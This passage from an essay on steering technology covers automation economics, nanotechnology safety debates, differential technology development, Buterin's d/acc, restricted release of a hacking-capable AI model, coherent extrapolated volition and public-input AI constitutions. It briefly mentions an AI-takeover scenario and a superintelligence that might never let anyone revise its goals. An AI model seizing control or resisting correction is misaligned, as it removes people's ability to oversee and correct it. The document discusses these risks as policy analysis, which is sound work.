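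Officials can therefore support several tools and use early results to drop the ones that hurt workers. The Collingridge dilemma limits this approach, because a company that has reorganised its staff around a tool will resist giving it up. A tool's effects can also change with use, because records of people working with an AI assistant are good data for training a system to do the work without those people.

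*Data-Driven Automation (2026)* raises doubts about whether slower automation is the right aim. It models machines that improve with data, which firms generate by using them. When an economy needs many kinds of task done together, the tasks with little data limit overall output, and firms invest too little in them. A planner who corrected this would speed up automation. The result concerns efficiency more than the division of income, so it does not refute Korinek and Stiglitz, but it does mean that markets can automate too slowly as well as too quickly.

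### What if rivals automate anyway?

A company that doesn't automate while its competitors cut costs may lose its customers and then its workers' jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a version of this problem in which every company would be better off if all of them automated less. Let *s* be what a company saves by automating a job, *d* the spending that companies lose when the displaced worker has less money, *k* the rate at which further automation gets harder, and *N* the number of companies. A company acting alone bears only its share of the lost spending, so it automates a fraction (*s* − *d*/*N*)/*k* of its jobs. If the companies decided together, they would choose (*s* − *d*)/*k*. With *s* = 4, *d* = 3, *k* = 10 and ten companies, companies acting alone automate 37 per cent of jobs, although 10 per cent would give them the highest profits.

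In this model, appeals to a company's conscience accomplish little, but taxing automation at every company could help them all. The result depends on the lost spending, so if the government replaces displaced workers' incomes, or if the owners spend their extra profits on the same companies' products, both *d* and the gap shrink. Bell and the automation commission made much the same point about demand in the 1960s.

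A national tax does not apply to foreign companies, so using taxes to steer technology is riskiest in industries that compete with imports. It is safer in hospitals and schools, where the patient or pupil is usually nearby and the government pays much of the bill. This is a good reason to start there, as Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest. But starting there leaves out many of the programmers, customer service workers and translators whose work companies can already automate or buy from abroad.

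### How long steering would be useful

Acemoglu and his co-authors wrote in February 2026 that machines able to do nearly all human work were a long way off. They argued partly that an automatic system has to be almost flawless, while an assistant can be useful even if it makes mistakes. AI agents can now finish longer tasks unaided than they could then, which weakens this argument for some jobs, especially in software. Their other argument is still sound. Since nobody knows when such machines will arrive, it would be reckless to prepare only for their arriving soon.

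Korinek and Stiglitz find that the value of steering rises at first as technology makes labour less valuable, then falls once labour's value drops below a critical point. Steering works through wages, so it cannot do much when wages are tiny. In the earlier example, B raised workers' income by 30 per cent. Suppose workers earn only 5 under A, while owners earn 105. A technology that again raises workers' income by 30 per cent, and lowers output by 5, gives workers 6.5 and owners 98.5. Owners lose 6.5 and workers gain 1.5, so steering is better than transferring income only if more than 77 per cent of each transfer is lost.

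In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek recommends steering AI now to gain time while governments build ways to share income that do not depend on jobs. He suggests public stakes in AI companies, or a universal income that starts small and grows with non-labour income. The two efforts would have to overlap, because steering can be slow. Hospitals took most of a decade to adopt electronic records, even with federal money and penalties. If AI devalues most work over a similar period, a purchasing programme begun today would reach its full effect about when wages became a poor way to support people.

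## Deciding which technologies come first: from nanotechnology to defensive AI

Economists who want AI to help workers mostly ask which tools companies should build. Some writers on catastrophic risk care more about the order in which technologies arrive. They expect people to build dangerous technologies sooner or later, and they want the protection to be ready first. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds an early version of this idea among the Mohists, a school in China's Warring States period that tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and helped threatened cities defend themselves. The modern version began with advanced nanotechnology, which nobody has built yet.

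### Drexler's assemblers

In *Engines of Creation*, published in 1986, Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines called assemblers that would put atoms where people wanted them and could build almost anything, including more assemblers. Goods would become very cheap, and similar machines could repair diseased cells. But if each assembler copied itself every 1,000 seconds, one would become about 69 billion in ten hours. Drexler feared that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread through the living world and destroy it. People came to call this disaster grey goo.

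Drexler also expected destructive replicators to arrive before the defences against them, because the defences would be far harder to design. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), the anniversary edition, compares the replicator to a bacterium and the defence to an immune system.

Drexler considered several ways of stopping nanotechnology research and rejected them all. He argued that if the democracies gave it up, a more repressive state would take the lead. A worldwide ban would have no natural place to draw the line, because biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small, useful steps. Inspectors could also hardly find microscopic weapons. He wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay" while people prepared.

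In his plan, the democracies would develop assemblers first and give the public only limited ones, which could make a house or a computer but could not copy themselves indefinitely. Scientists would do freer experiments in sealed laboratories the size of a thumb. Each would have a workspace no wider than a human hair, and a charge that would burn everything inside if anyone tried to break in. Engineers would use these laboratories to test defences against replicators until they had designed an "active shield", a population of machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt germs.

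The laboratories were an ingenious way to let many people work on the defence without giving any of them the weapon. But the plan depended heavily on whoever got assemblers first. Drexler thought this group would probably use its military advantage to stop opponents from catching up. Everyone else would have to trust it with more power than any government has ever had. He hoped that open, stable institutions would reassure the Soviet Union, which had refused to trust an American plan for controlling atomic energy in 1946.

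### Rules for machines that did not exist

The Foresight Institute, which Feinberg later advised, began the same year as the book. In February 1999 it held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines. Under the version it released in June 2000, nobody should make an artificial replicator that could copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

The guidelines offered designers several ways to comply. They could make a replicator depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it could not keep working outside the laboratory. This resembles the biological containment proposed at Asilomar. A replicator could also receive its instructions by broadcast and stop when the signal stopped. Finally, designers could encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble the whole thing, which would prevent it from evolving through small changes.

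The institute modelled its guidelines on the NIH rules for recombinant DNA, and pointed out that privately funded laboratories had followed those rules voluntarily. But NIH paid for most of the research it regulated, while the institute controlled neither money nor supplies. It suggested insurance discounts for companies that complied, and wanted to keep the most powerful tools from those that did not. It declined to back a treaty, partly because a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. The same objection applies at least as strongly to voluntary guidelines. Jacobstein (2006) published the sixth version, still a draft, as *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*.

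### Joy's case for giving up whole fields

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found some of Drexler's safeguards naive. In an article for Wired, Joy (2000) argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were in one way more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A bomb needs rare materials and large, protected facilities, but the newer technologies might need only knowledge, which people can copy freely, and their products might be able to copy themselves. Companies were also developing the technologies for profit, so no government could keep them inside a few national laboratories.

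Joy thought shields would not help, because Drexler's active shield could develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the living world it was supposed to protect. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic course. This meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by giving up the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He thought people could choose what to give up more easily if they first agreed, as a species, on what they wanted, an agreement Feinberg had tried to organise.

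Joy cited as a precedent the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Such weapons took great effort to create but were easy to copy, so developing them would have created new threats to the United States. This reasoning was sound, but it covered only weapons, which had no customers outside the military. The treaty that followed has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it. Joy wanted verification across whole commercial industries and admitted that people would lose some privacy and freedom as a result.

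The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears. But Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that banning a whole field would drive it underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as the Foresight rule against free-living replicators. As evidence that defences can keep up, he cited computer viruses, whose damage he put at much less than a thousandth of the benefits of computers and networks. This is only mildly reassuring, because a population cannot be restored after a plague the way a computer can be restored from a backup. Kurzweil replied that society would respond far more intensely to a deadly replicator, which is probably true, though it might respond too late.

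John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto thought Joy had left society out of his forecast. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) recall that enthusiasts in the 1950s predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators and worried neighbours of failed reactors then slowed the industry to a crawl. However, some of that resistance came only after accidents, and Joy feared accidents that nobody would survive. Brown and Duguid were right that nanotechnology was still almost entirely at the design stage. They also wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language, but AI has since proved them wrong.

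Others objected that nobody could choose what to relinquish. Max More called Joy's ideas unrealistic in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). According to the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos asked how anyone could judge technologies in advance when people still could not say whether cars were good or bad on balance. But people can see that lead in petrol was a mistake without deciding whether cars are good overall. Narrow judgments are easier than broad ones, which supports Kurzweil's version of relinquishment over Joy's.

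### The law of 2003 and the machines that did not arrive

In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The Act required the government's nanotechnology programme to study ethical, legal and environmental concerns as well as the technology itself, and specifically mentioned AI that exceeds human capacity. The programme also had to seek public views through methods such as citizens' panels and consensus conferences, which Denmark had developed. A separate clause required a study of responsible development, including self-replicating machines and possible defences against them. The Act did not ban any technology or give citizens' panels a say over the budget.

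By then the leaders of American nanotechnology had distanced themselves from assemblers. Most of them worked on particles, coatings and electronics, and they did not want the public to expect miracles or fear a plague. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, said that Drexler's machines were impossible. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, lists the physicist Richard Jones and Britain's Royal Society among the other critics, and notes Drexler's reply that they had misunderstood him. In 2006 a National Research Council committee took a middle position, finding that the speed and error rate of such systems could be calculated in theory but not predicted with confidence.

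Drexler himself had dropped the free-floating assembler after further study convinced him that a desktop factory with fixed machinery would be simpler and more efficient, and would make tiny self-copying machines unnecessary. He and Chris Phoenix made the safety case in a 2004 paper, which the Foresight Institute announced in *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004). Nobody has built the desktop factory either. In 1996 the institute had offered $250,000 for a working nanoscale robot arm and computing device. The prize was still unclaimed some twenty years later, when the institute wrote its history.

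The guidelines were never tested, because nobody knew how to do what they prohibited. The debate also did some harm, since fear of grey goo made many scientists reluctant to take any of Drexler's ideas seriously.

### Differential technology development

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned Drexler's concern with timing into a general rule, now usually called differential technology development. He thought a ban could rarely stop a feasible and profitable technology completely, and a single breach of a ban on a self-replicating technology might be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrived, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for example, this meant promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors, and delaying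 the means of biological warfare.

Bostrom applied the rule to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and advanced nanotechnology. He argued that superintelligence should come first because it could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 20 per cent risk, which falls to 2 per cent if superintelligence already exists. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98, or about 12 per cent.

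These figures assume that hurrying does not make superintelligence itself more dangerous. If a rushed superintelligence carried a risk of more than about 27 per cent, the advantage would disappear. Drexler's kind of nanotechnology has still not arrived, so it is no longer much of a reason to hurry.

Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) gave a fuller account in *Differential technology development*, written for the governments, charities and companies that pay for research. They pointed out that one technology can reduce the risk from another in several ways.

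| Type | How it reduces the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the risky technology so that it is less likely to do harm | Laboratory bacteria that cannot survive outside |
| Defensive technology | Limits the harm that the risky technology can do | Air filters that remove an engineered virus |
| Substitute technology | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Wind power in place of coal |

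Drexler's desktop factory would be a substitute for free-floating assemblers. People may buy substitutes for their own sake, which is an advantage the other types lack. Clean energy also shows that changing the order can help long after a technology has begun to cause harm. In that respect the approach is less exposed to the Collingridge dilemma than most kinds of steering, since it may be possible to advance a substitute even when the original technology is too entrenched to remove.

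Shortening the time between a danger and its defence can substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a danger arrives five years before its defence and carries a 3 per cent risk of catastrophe in each of those years. The total risk is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 per cent. If people bring the defence forward by two years, the risk falls to 1 − 0.97³, or about 9 per cent. Delaying the danger by two years would have the same effect.

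The example assumes that the defence works perfectly once it arrives. If it stopped only 80 per cent of the danger, a risk of 0.6 per cent a year would remain. Over the next twenty years that would add up to about 11 per cent, roughly twice the risk that the two-year head start removed. A more effective defence can therefore be worth more than an earlier one.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

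Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed his own version in a November 2023 essay. Some technologists were then calling for faster progress of every kind, under the name "effective accelerationism". Buterin called his alternative "d/acc"; the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He wanted to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples included cleaner indoor air, more secure software, infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis, and tools that help readers recognise false claims.

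Buterin cared more than Drexler or Bostrom about who would control the protection. Drexler relied on a leading power, and Bostrom included surveillance among the technologies worth promoting. Buterin feared that a world made safe in these ways would be easy to tyrannise. An air filter protects everyone in the room without giving anybody power over them. A surveillance network might prevent more attacks, but whoever runs it can also use it against critics.

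Buterin changed the proposal in January 2025 because he thought very capable AI might arrive before the defences were ready. He suggested making people who use, deploy or develop AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he was willing to consider a temporary worldwide cut in computing power, a much more centralised measure than anything else in his plan. His reply that July to "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over the world, was somewhat more hopeful. He argued that the scenario greatly increased the abilities of its most advanced AI but barely improved everyone else's defences. This criticism is reasonable if defenders have access to nearly equal systems and enough time to build what those systems design.

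### Three doubtful assumptions

All these versions assume that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted this in a 1955 essay, writing that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs" (quoted in Nielsen, 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*). In 2001, for example, Australian scientists who wanted to control mice by making them infertile reported that an altered mousepox virus had killed the animals instead, including some that were resistant or vaccinated. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who gives it to his own soldiers first. But some cases are clearer, such as air filters, which are hard to use in an attack, and funders can begin with those.

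People must also be able to change the order. Drexler's shields required assemblers, and a vaccine usually requires some knowledge of the germ, but people can do much of the work beforehand. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days because researchers had already spent years on related viruses. Testing and manufacture took most of the year. Spending more on those stages before the next epidemic could bring a vaccine forward by months. However, some dangers may have no defence. Nielsen thinks that people may one day discover cheap and simple ways to cause a catastrophe, and that the only protection against the worst of them would be to hold back the science that leads to them.

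Finally, work on the defence can speed up the danger. In 2017, researchers concerned with AI safety helped develop a way of training AI on people's judgments of its behaviour. The method made language models better at following instructions, but also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which drew far more money into AI. In the earlier example, suppose the work that brings the defence forward by two years also brings the danger forward by one. The gap shrinks from five years to four, and the risk falls only to about 11 per cent. If both arrive two years earlier, the gap stays the same and people face the danger sooner.

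### Giving software defenders a head start

In 2026 AI provided a practical test of whether defence could come first. A person or program that finds a flaw in software can use it to break in or report it so that someone can fix it. Anything that speeds up the search for flaws therefore helps both attackers and defenders, but a company can decide who gets to search with its AI first.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in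 finding them. Defenders may therefore have gained less than the publicity suggested, since exploiting flaws is mainly what attackers want to do. However, a software company can use a working attack to tell which of its many flaws to fix first.

The exclusive period was short. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. If those safeguards held, defenders kept part of their advantage for longer. But in October Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download were only six to seven months behind the best ones in cybersecurity. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker cannot take it back or reliably keep safeguards on it.

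A few months can still be valuable to defenders. Suppose fixes are ready at the start, and every two months owners install them on half of the computers that still need them. After two months half remain exposed, and after six months one in eight. In practice, protection would take longer, because somebody must first write and test each fix. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was wrong. Many hospitals and small firms also depend on old equipment that nobody updates.

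In November 2026, after a series of unrelated technology outages, the Associated Press reported in "Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes" that organisations were rushing to repair flaws that AI had found, and that rushed repairs can themselves cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for an outage at the National Security Agency.

Defenders can evidently get a head start when one company controls the dangerous ability and is willing to wait before selling it. Anthropic also chose who counted as a defender, a decision Buterin would probably want more people to share in. Giving defenders a head start against a pathogen would be much harder if its recipe were already public.

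### Who pays for protection

Markets usually provide too little protection of this kind, because most of the people it helps never pay for it. Governments and charities have filled part of the gap. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a competition for AI systems that repair software. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which aims to develop mathematical guarantees for AI in critical systems.

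In biology, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, funded by governments and foundations, aims to make it possible to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Buterin's Balvi fund supports work on pandemics, including cleaner indoor air. The Foresight Institute now funds AI safety and security as well as nanotechnology. The OpenAI Foundation made the largest promise. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, without saying how much would go to each or over how many years.

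Most of these programmes pay for invention, but a defence protects people only once someone installs it. American schools could use federal pandemic aid to improve ventilation, but the deadline for committing the last large round of that money passed in September 2024.

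## Asking humanity what it wants from AI

Protective technology can give humanity more time, but people still have to decide how to use that time. Feinberg wanted humanity to settle its goals before technology changed it irreversibly, and since 2004 others have returned to that problem with AI in mind. One proposal would have an AI work out what people would want if they were wiser, while another would give people a very long time to work it out themselves. Two AI companies have started much smaller, asking about a thousand people at a time how a chatbot should behave.

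### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who helped found a research institute on the safety of superintelligence, thought that a superintelligent AI would reshape the world around whatever goal its programmers gave it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should begin by working out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him, even though he asked for it.

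To do this for all of humanity, the AI would model the minds of everyone alive and estimate how their wishes would change if they knew more, thought faster and better, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together", influencing one another along the way.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, people's wish to be better is much of what keeps immoral desires out of their extrapolated volition. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself it is because Steve is dangerous. Fred also sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If his hatred faded, as he hopes it will, the thought of the murder would horrify him, so Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated volition.

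Yudkowsky had several reasons not to simply ask people what they want. People ask for things that will hurt them, as someone might with a genie. They also hold moral views that their descendants will find appalling. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of his proposal, gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to promote glorious deaths in battle. A modern list of principles might look just as bad in a few centuries, and a superintelligence might never let anyone change it.

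Yudkowsky also wanted to give people less reason to fight over the machine. He imagined members of al-Qaeda programming a superintelligence and asked what advice they might accept from him. He could not persuade them to program in his own values, any more than they could persuade him to program in the Qur'an. But each side could sensibly advise the other to distrust its present opinions and include all of humanity in the extrapolation.

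This partly solves a problem that Feinberg left open. He wanted people to choose before technology altered their values, but he also thought unaltered people had serious faults. CEV would give the choice to the people that present people would want to become. If a drug made workers content with dull jobs, their contentment would count only if they would have endorsed the drug's effect beforehand. However, the result might depend on the order in which the AI made its corrections. A devout man might lose his faith if he first learned more history, but if he first became more like the person he wished to be, he might become too devout to care about the history. Yudkowsky was willing to let the AI try two orders, but not to search through many until one gave an answer somebody liked.

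### When wishes conflict

Under Yudkowsky's CEV, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might prevail over a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. He also wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It should protect people from being turned into paperclips if nearly everyone would object, but leave pizza toppings alone if people would disagree about them. The AI would keep options open where humanity's wishes depended on decisions people had not yet made, and would shut down safely if those wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate.

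He changed his mind about part of this within two days of writing it. He feared that if the AI started with rules requiring compromise, people could remove those rules only by compromising, which might trap humanity in a poor system. He came to think that such rules might belong in whatever system was set up according to people's extrapolated wishes, rather than in the starting program.

Yudkowsky also wrote that the remaining problems might be impossible or ill-defined, and that he might scrap the idea in 2005. To predict people well enough, the AI might need simulations so detailed that they would themselves be people. He admitted that most of humanity might be selfish even after extrapolation. If 80 per cent cared only about themselves, they might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to rule this out with a built-in bill of rights because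 that would impose the programmers' morality on everyone, and he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

As a safeguard, he considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it. But the judge might not be able to tell moral progress from moral disaster, and could stop either. A judge from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have stopped it. Even most abolitionists of that time, he thought, would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

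According to Arbital, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is far too hard a goal for a first attempt at superintelligence, which should be given a limited task instead. Nobody has found a reliable way to extrapolate even one person's wishes, and it is unclear how anyone could check the result. Predicting how people will answer a survey is much easier, because the predictions can be checked against the answers they later give.

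### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed that people do the reflecting themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's task into three stages. People would first reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a very low level and keep it there. They would then enter a "long reflection" about what kind of future is best, and only after that take steps they could not reverse. Ord wanted the conclusions to survive lasting scrutiny as well as win the agreement of people alive at the time. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill suggested that the reflection might take tens of thousands of years, during which people would put off settling other stars.

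The long reflection is meant to correct two weaknesses in Branscomb's advice to keep options open. Waiting achieves little if somebody else acts first, or if people learn nothing in the meantime. But humanity would have to be extraordinarily safe throughout the reflection. Even if it cut the risk of catastrophe to 0.1 per cent a century, the risk over 10,000 years would still be about 10 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

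The economist Robin Hanson attacked the long reflection in 2021, arguing that preventing irreversible change everywhere would take something like a world government, which might never give up its control. This is a serious problem, because a government that lasts for thousands of years is itself almost irreversible. MacAskill recognised a version of the problem in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), accepting that people might have to make some institutions permanent to keep everything else open. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) sets a less demanding goal, "viatopia", a condition from which society can guide itself toward the best outcomes without yet knowing what they are. The risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. The long reflection is one form viatopia might take.

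### Will humanity get to choose?

All these plans assume that somebody can keep the world stable long enough to choose. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers what will happen if nobody can. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may have been like this. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land. Farmers therefore tended to win fights over territory, and hunter-gatherers had to move, die or start farming.

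Assadi argues that humanity could avoid such a future in three ways. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. States could coordinate closely enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could safely ignore its rivals. If these are the only ways, the chance that humanity fails to choose is at least the chance that it gets none of them. Suppose the chance of a world government is 40 per cent, the chance of strong coordination if there is no world government is 30 per cent, and the chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither is also 30 per cent. The chance of getting none is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29 per cent.

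Modern countries often keep rules that put them at a competitive disadvantage, which is some evidence against Assadi's view. He gives restrictions on nuclear power as a possible example. But he thinks this freedom may be temporary, because it depends on people being much richer than they need to be to survive and on technology changing too fast for competition to eliminate every uncompetitive practice. AI could end this freedom or preserve it. Digital minds that copy and modify themselves might quickly evolve whatever traits are most competitive, but AI systems with fixed goals could enforce a choice indefinitely. Assadi would count that as humanity choosing its future even if only some group of humans had set the goals, which is a much lower standard than Feinberg's.

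People might survive and have the power to choose, yet still not agree. MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, but expects the future that follows to be less than a tenth as good as it could be. At exactly 80 per cent and one tenth, removing every risk to survival would gain 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72 per cent. This comparison places all futures on a single scale, which people with different values would draw up differently.

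MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people will come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. MacAskill notes that someone who doubts there is one correct view can take "correct" to mean the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. This is close to CEV for one person, but two people who reflect carefully may still reach very different preferences. They may agree today that hospitals are good, but one may eventually want to fill the galaxy with simple, blissful minds, which the other would consider a horrible waste.

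Compromise could help if, for example, one group cares mostly about Earth and another mostly about distant galaxies, because each can give up what it hardly values and get almost everything it wants. But bargaining also rewards threats. In 2023 Yudkowsky added an example to Arbital, crediting Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1 per cent of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and a random person becomes dictator if negotiations fail. Even if every other dictator would create heaven, failure is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to an ordinary person, who would do better to let the 1 per cent have all the world's resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use a random dictator as the baseline for bargaining, and that anyone who could miss this problem, possibly including himself, was not reliable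 enough to build CEV.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Attempts to consult actual people have avoided such extreme questions. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, started what it called Alignment Assemblies to find out how the public could help shape AI. Its best-documented experiment was with Anthropic, an AI company that trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles the models use to judge their own draft answers. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) quotes the organisers' request to the public: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

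For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. On a website called Polis, participants voted on proposed rules for an AI's constitution and could then add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought a constitution could not change, which left 275 statements.

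The organisers chose rules that both groups of participants supported, rather than just the most popular ones. Polis sorted participants into the two groups by how they voted, and the organisers scored each rule by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other has 300. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller one support a rule, it has about 76 per cent support overall but scores only 0.29 (0.95 × 0.3). A rule with 75 per cent support in both groups scores 0.56. The cut-off for the constitution was 0.723, which takes about 85 per cent agreement if both groups support a rule equally.

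About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and its rules more often encouraged good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Human raters found Anthropic's model slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to preferring it about 53 per cent of the time. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while Anthropic's refused to answer.

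These differences fit the two constitutions, but the researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its rules. The model trained on the public's rules was only an experiment, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported that it had added one principle from this work, on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

CIP has since run a series of Global Dialogues, in which about a thousand people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI online and vote on one another's answers. The dialogues reach far beyond the United States, but they are not directly connected to a model's training. A company would have to decide to use the results.

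### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI also worked with CIP in June 2023. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes how the partners asked members of the American public to rank the risks of AI, to inform tests and release decisions. A month earlier the company had offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic input. One winning team, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. Participants described the values behind their answers and then judged whether moving from one value to another would make a person wiser. About 89 per cent felt the process represented them well. This process comes closer to CEV than an ordinary survey does, because it asks people which changes in their values would be improvements. According to the news site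 OODA Loop, the grants led OpenAI to form a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its products.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the team's largest published test, which covered about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, without reading the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

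The 80 per cent figure may make the written rules look more popular than they are. OpenAI acknowledged that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which may partly explain why its rankings matched people's. The company used researchers and an AI system to turn the disagreements into proposed changes, but never showed participants the final proposals.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports what OpenAI did with them. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants had supported allowing more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass manipulation. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults, which participants also supported. The company changed its written rules but did not publish a test of whether its models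 then behaved differently.

OpenAI had the final say on whether to allow erotica. In October 2025 it announced that it would do so for adults, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision against critics, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. By March 2026 the company had dropped the plan. *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (Axios, 2026) quotes one expert who pointed to growing public pressure over children's safety and mental health, and another who called the reversal a business decision. The survey answers had not changed in the meantime, so if the pressure mattered, public complaints influenced OpenAI more than its own consultation did.

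### How these plans compare with Feinberg's

| Plan | Wishes | People | Who carries them out | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus Project | Actual, after discussion | Perhaps hundreds of millions | Existing institutions | No known procedure |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Idealised | Everyone alive | A superintelligence | It could replace its own program if people would want that |
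| Long reflection | Actual, after very long debate | Potentially everyone, over many generations | Not settled | Possible until people take an irreversible step |
| Anthropic and CIP, 2023 | Actual | 1,002 Americans | Anthropic | By the company at any time |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Actual | About 1,000 in 19 countries | OpenAI | By the company at any time |

The experiments involved hundreds of thousands of times fewer people than Feinberg wanted, but a random sample of 1,000 can measure opinion to within about three percentage points, even in a huge population. Neither sample was random, though. Anthropic's organisers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, and OpenAI's participants had to read English. The bigger weakness is that hardly anybody got to discuss the questions. Feinberg expected people to change their minds by talking to one another, but participants in both experiments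 gave their opinions separately. The only interaction was in Anthropic's experiment, where people voted on rules that others had written.

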